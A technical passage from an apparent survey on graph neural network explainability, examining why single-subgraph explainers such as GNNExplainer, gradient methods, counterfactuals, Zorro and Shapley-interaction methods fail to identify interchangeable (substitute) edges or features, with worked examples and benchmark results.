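The entropy penalty breaks this tie. At a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.139 to the loss when both masks are 0.5 and nothing when one is 1 and the other is 0, so the loss is lower with a single edge. If the masks start at 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty pushes the first up and the second down, so the starting values again determine which edge remains.

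Both GNNs follow the rule (a OR b) AND c, but at a size penalty of 0.1, one GNN's explanation has two edges and the other's has three. The masks depend on the rule, how the score responds to fractional edges, and the penalties the user sets.

### Independent edge probabilities

Reading the mask values as probabilities does not help either. Ideally, a distribution over explanations would give {a, c} and {b, c} a probability of 0.5 each, so edges a and b would each appear with probability 0.5. But GNNExplainer assumes that edges are independent, which makes four outcomes equally likely: only a, only b, both and neither. A quarter of the sampled subgraphs contain neither edge and are not sufficient.

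No other choice of probabilities fixes this. Let p and q be the independent probabilities of a and b. Ruling out "both" requires pq = 0, so one of the probabilities must be 0. Ruling out "neither" requires (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0, so one of them must be 1. Independent probabilities can therefore express "exactly one of a and b" only by fixing which one it is.

Even if GNNExplainer let edges depend on each other, it could not tell substitutes from complements, because it averages the subgraphs before running the GNN. A distribution for substitutes might include a half of the time and b the other half, while one for complements might include both half of the time and neither otherwise. Both distributions average to the same graph, with a and b at 0.5, so the GNN receives the same input.

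The independence assumption is common in later work. *GNNX-BENCH* describes an explainer that builds on GNNExplainer by modelling the explanation as a random graph with conditionally independent edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also treats edges as independent samples when it analyses how stable predictions are under random masks. Assuming independence makes the mathematics tractable, since 100 edges need only 100 probabilities, but those probabilities can't represent that one edge matters only when another is missing.

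### A feature mask shared by all nodes

The feature mask in Ying and colleagues' method also cannot show that the same feature at two nodes is interchangeable, because it applies one value per feature to all nodes. Suppose a GNN labels a molecule "positive" if node u or node v is a nitrogen atom, and both are. To show that they are substitutes, a test has to remove the nitrogen feature from one node and keep it at the other, but the mask can only weaken the feature at both nodes or at neither.

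If the two features differ, the mask can separate them, but it hides a feature at every node in the graph. Suppose oxygen at v could replace nitrogen at u, and the prediction also requires nitrogen at a third node, w. Masking nitrogen also removes it from w, which makes the prediction negative. The test would then suggest that nitrogen has no substitute, even though oxygen at v could replace the nitrogen at u.

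PyTorch Geometric's option to learn a separate mask value for every feature of every node removes this limitation. The optimisation can then keep nitrogen at u and drop it at v, but this recreates the OR problem with features instead of edges. The user sees one nitrogen atom in the explanation and does not learn that the other would have been enough.

In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues warn about a related misreading. Users tend to assume that whatever a mask keeps is responsible for the prediction, even when nodes with the same label also appear outside the mask. In the molecule, a user might conclude that the atom at u is special. Looking for the same feature outside the explanation is a sensible check, but finding it would not show that the GNN could use it there.

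### Gradients and single deletions

Methods that score edges one at a time fail in a different way. Single-edge deletion scores an edge by subtracting the output without it from the output with it. In the OR example, removing a leaves b, and removing b leaves a, so both edges score zero. Their gradients are also zero. With c present, the output is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so its derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero because b is 1 in the actual graph. The same holds for b.

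The next table compares four rules, with AND computed by multiplying the edge values. The scores are the same for gradients and single deletions.

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a AND c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a OR b) AND c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a AND b AND c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For (a OR b) AND c, the scores are the same as for a GNN that uses only c, so the substitutes a and b look like edges that the GNN ignores. Keeping only the edges with nonzero scores gives {c}, which is not sufficient.

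An edge mask avoids this failure because it does not start at the full graph. When both masks are at 0.5, the derivative with respect to each is 0.5, so both edges have an effect and at least one survives. Ying and colleagues make a related argument against gradient methods, which is that gradients can saturate, or become close to zero for inputs that matter. They add that the problem is worse for inputs like edges, where the gradient may be large only within a very small interval.

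If the GNN adds the messages, a and b get nonzero scores, but these scores don't show whether a and b are substitutes. Suppose two GNNs have scores before the sigmoid of 2s − 5 and 2s − 7, where s = a + b + 2c. The first predicts "positive" when s is at least 3, which means (a OR b) AND c, so a and b are substitutes. The second predicts "positive" only when s is 4, which means a AND b AND c, so they are complements. Yet in both GNNs the gradients are 2 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, and deleting the edges one at a time changes the score by the same amounts, because the two scores differ only by a constant.

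### Necessary sets can name the pair

The strongest argument that a single subgraph can reveal interchangeable inputs comes from necessary sets, meaning sets whose removal changes the prediction. In the running example, the minimal necessary sets are {c} and {a, b}, and the second consists of the two substitutes.

If {a, b} is a minimal necessary set, removing both edges changes the prediction but removing only one does not, so a and b are by definition substitutes when the rest of the graph is held fixed. In a minimal necessary set of three edges, any one is enough to preserve the prediction when the other two are missing. For the rule (a OR b OR d) AND c, the three-edge set is {a, b, d}. Tests that remove two edges at a time would miss it, because the third edge always preserves the prediction.

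In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a given collection. The result builds on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems and applies to classifiers in general.

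The running example shows why. Removing edges changes the prediction only if it breaks every sufficient set, since any set left intact would preserve the prediction. Removing c breaks both {a, c} and {b, c}, as does removing a and b together. Conversely, a sufficient set must include c and at least one of a and b, so the smallest sufficient sets are again {a, c} and {b, c}.

The duality relies on the strict definition of sufficiency, in which adding more of the graph must not change the label. In the earlier example with messages of 3, 3 and −4, removing either edge with message 3 from the full graph makes the label negative. Under the strict definition, the only minimal sufficient set therefore contains both edges, and its minimal hitting sets, each containing one of the two edges, are the correct necessary sets. If an explainer tests the edges only in isolation, however, each gives a positive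 label by itself, so even two different subgraphs can wrongly suggest that inputs are substitutes.

An example from Darwiche and Ji shows how much more the necessary sets can reveal. A classifier admits an applicant, Luna, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. One minimal sufficient set is the exam, the grades and the hometown. By itself, it gives no hint that the exam could be replaced. The minimal necessary sets are:

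- the hometown
- the exam and the grades
- the exam and the work experience
- the grades, the work experience and the earlier application

The second and third sets show that the exam has two substitutes, good grades and work experience. Without the exam, Luna needs both, so each substitute works only when the other is present.

Ignatiev and colleagues found pairs like these in a classifier that distinguishes real images of handwritten digits from generated ones. In one image, changing a single pixel near the edge was enough to change the prediction. In the middle, no single pixel was enough, but some pairs were. Each such pair was a minimal set, so the prediction stayed the same if either pixel kept its value and only the other changed.

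### The smallest change leaves out the substitutes

A counterfactual explainer searches for a small set and usually returns only one. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction. In the running example, this is {c}. For Luna, it is the hometown, which reveals a bias in the classifier but gives no information about the exam.

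This preference systematically makes substitutes harder to find. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the necessary sets with one element are exactly the inputs that appear in every minimal sufficient set. These inputs have no substitute. Sets that identify substitutes have at least two elements, so the smallest-change search returns one only if no single removal changes the prediction. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments with tree-based models on six tabular datasets, many of the necessary sets had one element.

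Some methods accept any necessary set that has no smaller necessary set inside it, even if another necessary set has fewer edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) defines counterfactual explanations for GNNs this way, as minimal sets of edges to add or delete. If only deletions are possible, {c} and {a, b} both qualify in the running example. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes a condition that ensures there is only one minimal set. When that condition fails, the paper suggests breaking ties, for instance alphabetically, which would select {a, b} here but could select {c} if the edges had different names.

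Listing all the minimal sets would solve the problem. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an input is in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal necessary set. A complete list of either kind would therefore include b but not an edge that the GNN ignores. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) says that the duality between the two kinds of set makes efficient algorithms for listing them possible.

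The amount of computation needed depends on the model. Ignatiev and colleagues needed between a few dozen and several hundred logical checks per prediction on average for their tree-based models, and sometimes several thousand. The average number of minimal necessary sets per prediction ranged from 2 to about 67 across the datasets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often do it in practice. A GNN's computation graph can contain hundreds of edges, each counted as a separate input.

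The user can partly remedy this without a complete list. After a counterfactual explainer returns {c}, the user can forbid it to remove c and run it again. In the running example, the smallest remaining answer is {a, b}. The user can then run the GNN twice more, once with only a restored and once with only b restored. If the prediction is positive both times, the pair is minimal and the two edges are substitutes in this graph.

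## What do experiments find when the evidence is redundant?

Experiments show that GNNs often have more evidence for a prediction than they need, and that explainers can leave much of it out. The experiments do not directly test whether explainers can identify which inputs are interchangeable.

### Parts of a planted motif

In benchmarks with planted motifs, evaluators treat the whole motif as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, 2021) checked whether a GNN needs all of it. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on BA-Shapes, where a node's label depends on its place in a five-node, house-shaped motif, and ran it on different parts of the motif.

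A house is a square with a triangle on top, and the two shapes share the edge between the "shoulder" nodes. When the target was the left shoulder, the house alone, the square alone, and the triangle alone each led to the correct label in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy.

This resembles the rule (a OR b) AND c, where c is the shared edge, a is the two roof edges, and b is the other three edges of the square. Groups a and b would then be substitutes for each other, provided that the shared edge isn't enough by itself.

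An evaluation that expects the whole house penalises an explainer for finding a smaller sufficient part:

| Explanation of a shoulder node | House edges found | Correct label when kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| House | 6 of 6 | nearly always |
| Square | 4 of 6 | nearly always |
| Triangle | 3 of 6 | nearly always |

With six edges allowed, GNNExplainer found 51% of the house edges for shoulder nodes, 57% for bottom nodes and 65% for top nodes. Some edges could be missing because a smaller part of the house was sufficient, but that does not explain all the missing edges. For 66% of the top nodes, the six selected edges changed the GNN's label, so those explanations were not sufficient. Across BA-Shapes, the label changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's. A low score against the motif can therefore mean either that the explainer found an alternative or that it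 failed.

Himmelhuber and colleagues also measured the GNN's average entropy with different parts of the graph in place.

| Input | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole computation graph | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the house gives only slightly lower entropy than the node alone. If these values use natural logarithms, the maximum for four labels is 1.39, so the GNN was quite uncertain about top nodes with either input. A more confident GNN might need more or less of the house. The results come from one type of GNN on one dataset, so they show that a motif can contain redundant evidence but not how often this happens.

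To fix this, the paper proposes testing several candidate motifs around the target and using the best one as the new answer key. This would remove unnecessary edges from the key. But if the square and the triangle work equally well, choosing one of them would still penalise an explainer that finds the other.

High agreement with a planted motif can also be misleading. *Zorro* applied explainers to a GNN at several stages of its training on BA-Community. At the start, when the weights were random and the GNN labelled none of the motif nodes correctly, 94% of the nodes selected by a gradient method belonged to the house motif. After 2,000 rounds of training, the GNN labelled 76% of motif nodes correctly, but the gradient method's share had fallen to 87%. The method probably did well at first because it favoured nodes near the target node, which tend to be in the same house.

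### Benchmarks with several correct answers

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) uses three benchmarks called infection, community and saturation. Its code repeats each experiment ten times by default. The code uses a four-layer GNN for all but the saturation experiment, which uses one layer and is also labelled the "negative evidence" experiment. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), the paper tested GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer, integrated gradients, saliency and occlusion. PGM-Explainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to the GNN's behaviour, saliency uses plain gradients, and occlusion removes inputs and measures the effect.

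Negative evidence is input that counts against the predicted label. If a node has five red neighbours and three blue ones, and the label is "more red", the edges to the blue neighbours are negative evidence. The edges to the red neighbours are necessary as a group but individually redundant, because removing any one of them leaves four red neighbours, which still outnumber the blue ones.

In the infection task that Longa and colleagues use, two equally short paths may connect a node to an infected node. If the answer key lists only one of them, an explainer that returns the other scores zero even though its answer is correct.

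Longa and colleagues avoid this by accepting either path. An evaluator could also avoid it by testing only nodes with a single shortest path, but that would exclude the cases in which substitutes exist.

### Several explanations for one node

*Zorro* provides the most direct evidence that redundancy is common outside planted datasets. It searches for sets of nodes and features, instead of edges, that preserve the prediction regardless of the other features.

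To test a selection, Zorro keeps the selected features at the selected nodes. It replaces every other feature value with one drawn at random from the dataset, leaves all edges in place and runs the GNN. The selection's score is the share of 100 such tests in which the predicted label stays the same. The search starts with an empty selection and repeatedly adds the node or feature that raises the score most, considering ten candidates of each kind. It stops when the score reaches a threshold, either 0.85 or 0.98.

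The random values matter because setting the unselected features to zero can make almost any selection look sufficient. Suppose a GNN gives a positive label if its features add up to at least zero. With all features set to zero, the label is still positive, so the empty selection looks like a valid explanation. In practice, on the citation network PubMed, four types of GNN kept their original label for 36% to 50% of nodes when every feature was zero. Inputs count as substitutes only if the prediction fails when both are removed, so a test that sets features to zero could easily mistake irrelevant inputs for substitutes.

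Zorro's explanations are small. On Cora, another citation network, its average entropy scores for a graph convolutional network correspond to about 4 nodes and 7 features at the 0.85 threshold, and about 5 nodes and 15 features at 0.98. Half of the computation graphs had at least 19 nodes, and each node had 1,433 features. One explanation therefore leaves out most of the input, and other parts of the input may also be sufficient.

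A variant of Zorro looks for disjoint explanations by setting aside the first explanation and searching again, once without the features it has already selected and once without the nodes. For example, if the first explanation is feature 1 at node u, the next could be feature 2 at u or feature 1 at node v. Two explanations are disjoint if they share no node-feature pair, although they may share a node or a feature. Each search branches in the same way until the remaining inputs cannot reach the threshold.

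At a threshold of 0.85, this variant found 2 to 10 explanations for about half the 300 nodes tested. The pattern held for all the GNN types in the experiment. *Zorro* describes each explanation as a separate piece of evidence that would lead to the same decision, and predicts many more if explanations may overlap.

The exact counts need some caution because some of the 2 to 10 explanations may overlap. As published, the algorithm stops an explanation from reusing entries from earlier explanations in its own branch, but not from the other branch. For example, after starting with feature 1 at node u, both branches could use feature 2 at node v. The finding that many nodes have at least two explanations still holds, because each later explanation is disjoint from the first.

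The number of alternatives also depends on the threshold. A score of 0.85 allows the label to change in 15% of the tests, and a stricter threshold would probably leave fewer. Citation networks may also be more redundant than other graphs. Papers often cite papers on the same subject, so several neighbours can indicate the same label. A molecule whose label depends on one chemical group may not have another part that indicates it.

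Finally, Zorro never removes edges. On BA-Community, its explanations at the 0.85 threshold contained about two nodes on average, although the house has five. The original features of about two nodes were usually enough, but the GNN still received the house's full structure, so this does not mean that two nodes would be enough without the rest of the house.

### Redundancy in the data

Another way to measure redundancy is to keep only the inputs that an explainer selects and train a new GNN on them. *Zorro* did this with features on Cora. It combined the explanations of all training nodes, kept the most frequently selected features and retrained the GNN 20 times. With all 1,433 features, accuracy was 79%. With ten features it was 72%, and with 100 it was less than one percentage point below the original.

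Once those 100 features are available, the other 1,333 add little to accuracy. This is strong evidence that the dataset contains more information than the task needs, but it does not establish what the original GNN used, because a new GNN can learn to rely on inputs that the original one ignored.

The same problem affects tests that remove the selected inputs before retraining. Suppose every positive training graph contains edges a, b and c, and every negative one lacks c. If someone deletes edge a from every graph, the retrained GNN can still learn the labels from b and c, or from c alone. Accuracy stays the same whether the original GNN treated a and b as substitutes, required both, or ignored both. Retraining avoids running a GNN on graphs unlike its training data, but it replaces the model being explained.

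### What a single explanation leaves out

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' test on star-shaped graphs is still the clearest measurement of how much an explainer omits. In that test, GNNExplainer found only about a sixth of the correct edges. Zorro's results suggest that similar omissions occur in real citation networks, since a single explanation for a node that has several disjoint explanations must leave out the others.

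Explanations can also fail by including too much. On Cora, the entropy of GNNExplainer's feature mask was 7.27, which to two decimal places is the maximum for 1,433 features. The mask therefore gave nearly the same weight to every feature. Any substitutes were included along with every other feature, so a user could not have identified them.

### Different explanations from repeated runs

If a prediction has several sufficient sets, repeated runs may return different ones. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example from Graph-SST5, a dataset that represents sentences as graphs. For the same sentence, GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another.

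The two runs do not show that each phrase alone would have been enough for the GNN. The paper treats the difference between the runs as inconsistency, and it attributes inconsistent and spurious explanations to how the GNN processes its input.

In tests on several datasets and model designs, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that self-explainable GNNs trained with different random seeds give inconsistent explanations. They identify redundancy as the root cause, which they trace to penalties that are too weak to keep explanations small.

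*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* defines redundancy, in its summary for non-specialists, as extra parts that do not help in understanding the decision. Redundancy of this kind does not create substitutes, so variation in the extra parts does not show how the model handles a missing input.

*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* studies variation between models, which makes interchangeable inputs harder to identify. Two GNNs trained on the same data may learn different rules, one requiring a and c and the other requiring b and c. Their explanations would differ even though a and b are not interchangeable in either GNN. Rerunning GNNExplainer on one trained GNN avoids this problem because the model stays the same.

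Explanation size can vary widely even when accuracy is stable. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that GSAT's accuracy on BENZENE, a dataset of molecules, was 91.5%, with a spread of 0.9 points. Its average explanation size, on a percentage scale, was 57.1, with a spread of 10.2 points.

To reduce the variation, Tai and colleagues combine several independently trained models into an ensemble and treat edges on which the models disagree as unreliable. Using five models requires about 400% more computation. The method may remove substitutes along with irrelevant edges. If three models select edge a and two select edge b, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and a cutoff of 0.5 keeps only a. The explanation is more stable, but it no longer shows that b was an alternative for some models.

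### Applying a model to its own explanation

Explanations can change even without a new seed. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, feed the subgraph that a self-explainable GNN selects back into the same GNN, which often selects a different subgraph the second time. On datasets with known explanations, most of the change occurs in edges labelled as unimportant, while the scores of important edges stay stable.

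*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the change to message passing. The selector scores an edge from the representations of its end nodes, which depend on messages from the surrounding graph. When the first explanation weakens some of those messages, the representations change, and so can the scores. The paper proposes that a selector learns stable high scores for some edges and stable low scores for others, while the remaining edges' scores depend mainly on their surroundings.

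To test this idea, the paper varied the size penalty on a synthetic dataset with two motifs and measured whether edges whose surroundings changed more also had larger changes in their scores. Under a weak penalty, this was mainly true of unimportant edges. As the penalty grew, the scores of important edges also became more sensitive to their surroundings, and at the strongest setting they could be more sensitive than those of unimportant edges. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 97% under weak penalties to 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1.

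Therefore, no penalty weight is likely to produce an explanation that contains all the substitutes and nothing else. With a weak penalty, the explanation can include both a and b, but also irrelevant edges. A stronger penalty removes irrelevant edges but also favours dropping either a or b, because either one is enough for the prediction. If the penalty is too strong, even the scores of necessary edges can become unstable.

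The proposed correction, called self-denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changes between the two passes:

new score = max(0, (1 − η × change) × first score).

The user sets η, which determines how much instability lowers an edge's score. With η = 1, an edge whose score goes from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a new score of (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45. An edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks above the first edge. This adjustment improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added about 4% to 6% to the computation.

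These results suggest that much of the instability is noise, but the correction could also hide substitutes. If the selector raises b's score when a becomes weaker, b's score is unstable because b can replace a. Self-denoising would then lower b's score. The evaluation would not detect this because the datasets label the edges that belong to the known explanation, but not which edges could replace each other.

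Tai and colleagues use the same signal during training. They train the model normally, then fine-tune its selector and classifier so that the first and second explanations match. In an example with five independently trained models, the explanations became more similar to each other and closer to human annotations.

However, two self-consistent models can still give different explanations. In the running example, one model could select edges a and c from the full graph, and select them again when given only those two edges. Another could do the same with b and c.

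The three kinds of variation therefore support different conclusions:

| Repeated step | What changes | Possible causes other than substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Running GNNExplainer again on the same GNN | The selected edges | Irrelevant edges, or an explanation that is not sufficient |
| Training a self-explainable GNN again | The model and its explanations | Different learned rules, or irrelevant edges |
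| Applying a self-explainable GNN to its own explanation | The edge scores | Changes in the messages around an edge |

### Which input replaces which

Himmelhuber and colleagues came closest to finding substitutes when they ran the GNN on the square and the triangle separately. But to show that the roof edges and the lower edges are substitutes, they would also have had to remove each group separately, then both together, while keeping the rest of the graph fixed.

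Zorro's search has a similar gap. It continues until the remaining input cannot reach the threshold, which shows that the explanations it has found contain much of the evidence. But it tests each explanation with everything else randomised, whereas the definition of substitutes keeps everything else at its actual value. A prediction could stay the same after two disjoint explanations are removed, because many weaker inputs together still support it.

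Disjoint explanations also do not show how individual inputs match up. Suppose a search finds that nodes 1 and 2 are sufficient, and that nodes 3 and 4 are sufficient too. At least two rules fit this result:

| Nodes kept | (1 AND 2) OR (3 AND 4) | Any two of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | positive | positive |
| 3 and 4 | positive | positive |
| 3 and 2 | negative | positive |

Under the second rule, node 3 can replace node 1 in the first explanation, but under the first rule the user has to replace the whole pair. The rules differ only in the last row, which a search for disjoint explanations never tests.

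A direct test would need a GNN whose interchangeable inputs are already known, and a score for how well explainers identify them as pairs or groups. The star-shaped graphs meet the first requirement because the edges that support the prediction can replace each other. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored only whether the explainers selected the correct edges, so GraphMask could reach full recall without marking any of them as interchangeable.

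## Which other forms of explanation can name substitutes?

A list of subgraphs, scores for pairs of edges, and a logical rule can each express "either a or b", which a single subgraph cannot do because it is only a set of edges. These forms need more computation or data than a single subgraph, and some describe a whole class instead of one prediction. The papers that introduce them do not use the running example, so the values for edges a, b and c below come from applying their formulas to it.

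### Lists of sufficient subgraphs

The running example has two minimal sufficient sets, {a, c} and {b, c}. A user could find both with any explainer that reliably returns one such set at a time. They would delete one edge of the explanation, explain what remains, and repeat until the prediction changes.

| Edges deleted | Prediction | Explanation of the remaining graph |
|---|---|---|
| none | positive | a, c |
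| c | negative | – |
| a | positive | b, c |
| a and c | negative | – |
| a and b | negative | – |

The last row also shows that removing a and b together changes the label, although removing a alone does not. Another run with only b removed confirms that a and b are substitutes.

The search soon becomes slow. If every explanation has six edges and the user follows each branch through up to three deletions, there are up to 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 further graphs to explain. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds per molecule in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, so explaining all 258 would take more than an hour for one prediction. GNNExplainer also doesn't guarantee minimal sufficient sets, so the list could have gaps and errors.

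Even a perfect search can produce a list too long to use, as in the earlier case with 1,024 sets, but some long lists can be described briefly. Suppose a node has ten red neighbours and four blue ones, and the GNN labels it "more red". Under the strict definition of sufficiency, any five red neighbours are enough, because they outnumber the blue ones even when all four blue neighbours are present. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, so the complete list has 252 entries. The phrase "any five red neighbours" covers all of them, but a list has to include each one separately.

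A complete list also needs careful reading, because "b can replace a" may refer to the explanation or to the full graph.

| Minimal sufficient sets | Pair | Can one replace the other within an explanation? | Substitutes in the full graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c}, {b, c} | a and b | yes | yes |
| {a, c}, {b, c}, {d, c} | a and b | yes | no |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 and 3 | no | yes |

In the second row, a, b and d are substitutes only as a group, because d preserves the prediction when a and b are removed. The third row is the rule (1 AND 2) OR (3 AND 4), where 3 cannot replace 1 in the first explanation, {1, 2}. But 1 and 3 meet the definition of substitutes in the full graph, because removing 1 leaves {3, 4} intact, removing 3 leaves {1, 2} intact, and removing both leaves neither set intact.

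A partial list supports only some of these conclusions. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} prove that the GNN can make its prediction without a, but c may also be unnecessary, because an undiscovered set such as {a, b, d} might be enough for the prediction. Zorro's lists are also partial, because they contain only disjoint explanations.

### What Shapley values leave out

Interaction scores summarise how inputs work together without listing every sufficient set. They build on the Shapley value, which SubgraphX uses to score whole subgraphs. An edge's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding that edge to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the edges.

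With three edges there are six orders. In each order, one edge turns the prediction positive.

| Order of arrival | Edge that turns the prediction positive |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

The Shapley value of c is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and a and b each have 1/6. Shapley values distinguish a and b from an edge that the GNN ignores, whereas single-edge deletion gives all three a score of zero.

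Shapley values do not show whether a and b are substitutes or complements. For a rule with only two inputs, both "a AND b" and "a OR b" give each input a Shapley value of 1/2. The second edge added turns the prediction positive under AND, and the first does under OR. Each edge is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half. The running example has the same ambiguity, because the rule (a AND b) OR c, under which a and b are complements, also gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

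Equal Shapley values do not prove swap-equivalence either. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, list symmetry among the properties that define the Shapley value, which means that two inputs receive the same value if exchanging them never changes the output. The converse is false, because all four inputs in the earlier rule (p AND r) OR (q AND s) have the value 1/4, yet p cannot always be exchanged for q. Together, p and r are enough to satisfy the rule, but q and r are not.

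### Pairwise interactions

To find out how two inputs work together, an interaction score compares their joint effect with their separate effects. For a set T of other inputs that are present, and with v for the model's output, it computes

v(T with a and b) − v(T with a) − v(T with b) + v(T).

This is the calculation that distinguished substitutes from complements at the start, with the surrounding inputs now made explicit. Muschalik and colleagues call a positive result synergy and a negative one redundancy. The Shapley interaction index averages the results over all possible sets T, giving each size of T the same total weight. In the running example, only one other edge can be present or absent.

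| Pair | Third edge absent | Third edge present | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| b and c | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |

For (a AND b) OR c, all three signs are reversed. The index therefore separates two rules that have identical Shapley values.

Averaging over different surroundings can still hide substitutes. Suppose a prediction needs any two of the edges a, b and d, and all three are present. With d in place, either a or b is enough, so they are substitutes and the result is −1. Without d, the prediction needs both, and the result is +1. The index is the average of the two, which is zero, but two unrelated edges can also give zero.

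A negative value also has several possible causes. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) discusses a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on, but returns to its starting level when both are on. The table compares this with other cases that give a negative value.

| Relation | Both present | Only a | Only b | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
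| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| They cancel out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| b blocks a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both add to a settled prediction | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the interaction is negative because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the second input can raise it less. Neither input is needed for the label, so they are not substitutes.

The four outputs remove the ambiguity. If the label being explained counts as 1 and any other label as 0, the output with both inputs present is always 1. The result can then be −1 only when either input alone is enough to keep the label and removing both changes it. This test keeps every other edge in place, as the definition of substitutes requires, and needs no average. For a graph with 100 edges, testing every pair takes 5,051 runs: one on the full graph, 100 with one edge missing and 4,950 with two missing.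 That is 17 to 50 times as many runs as GNNExplainer's 100 to 300 steps, though these runs need no gradient computations. The test would still miss larger groups of substitutes.

Computing the full index is much harder. Janizek and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard in general. They compared methods on 1,000 inputs to an ordinary neural network and estimated that even an approximation with 200 samples would take about 1,000 hours if each input had 500 features.

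### Exact interactions in a message-passing model

GraphSHAP-IQ, a method by Muschalik and colleagues, reduces this computation by using the structure of a GNN. It treats nodes as the players. When a node is absent, it keeps the node's edges but replaces the node's features with their average over the graph, partly because GNNs perform poorly on isolated subgraphs.

The method starts from Möbius interactions, which assign to each group of inputs the part of the output that no smaller group accounts for. If a, b and c in the running example stand for the features of three outer nodes, the nonzero Möbius interactions are:

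- 1 for a and c
- 1 for b and c
- −1 for a, b and c together

The last value corrects for counting the positive prediction twice when both a and b are present. The model's output for any set of inputs is the sum of the values for all groups within that set. Shapley values and pairwise indices are weighted sums of these same values. For instance, a and b have no Möbius interaction as a pair, so their index is half of the three-way interaction of −1, or −1/2.

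A graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ Möbius interactions, but in many GNNs most of them are zero. A node's final representation depends only on its neighbourhood, the nodes in its computation graph. If the readout adds or averages these representations and the output layer is linear, the graph's score is a sum with one term per node, and each term depends only on that node's neighbourhood. A group of nodes that does not fit inside any single neighbourhood therefore has an interaction of exactly zero, and GraphSHAP-IQ can skip it.

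For example, in a one-layer GNN on a row of 30 nodes, only groups that fit within three consecutive nodes can interact. There are 116 such groups, including the empty one, out of more than a billion. Muschalik and colleagues report a similar reduction for a real molecule of 30 atoms, which took 7,693 model calls. The interactions highlighted the molecule's NO2 groups, in line with the known chemistry. They also report needing much less computation on several benchmark datasets.

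The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. A node with 40 neighbours already gives a neighbourhood of 41 nodes, which has 2⁴¹ subsets, or more than two trillion. Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximate version of the method for cases where the exact one needs too much computation.

The property that makes exact computation feasible also prevents the method from detecting some substitutes. Suppose a molecule has two NO2 groups more than six bonds apart, and a three-layer GNN with a linear readout labels it mutagenic. No atom's neighbourhood includes parts of both groups, so the interaction between them is zero, even though either group alone may be enough for the label.

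GraphSHAP-IQ can also miss nearby substitutes, because it explains the score before the GNN turns it into a probability. For example, either a or b is enough for the earlier GNN with a score of 2s − 5, while the one with a score of 2s − 7 needs both. The table shows the interaction between a and b when c is present.

| Output measured | Either a or b is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | −1 | +1 |
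| Probability | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| Score before conversion | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are sums of separate contributions, so they contain no interactions. The relation between a and b comes entirely from the threshold. An exact interaction score can therefore correctly describe the GNN's internal arithmetic without giving any information about which inputs can substitute for each other in producing the label.

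Muschalik and colleagues found that interactions are no longer limited to these neighbourhoods when the model has a deeper, non-linear readout. Distant substitutes could then have a nonzero score, but GraphSHAP-IQ could no longer skip most of the groups.

### From interactions to subgraphs and labels

Some methods compute interactions but report a simpler result. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to select a connected subgraph that explains a node's label. The search starts at the node and repeatedly adds the edge that most increases the subgraph's importance, which is the sum of the absolute interaction values of all groups of two or more of its edges.

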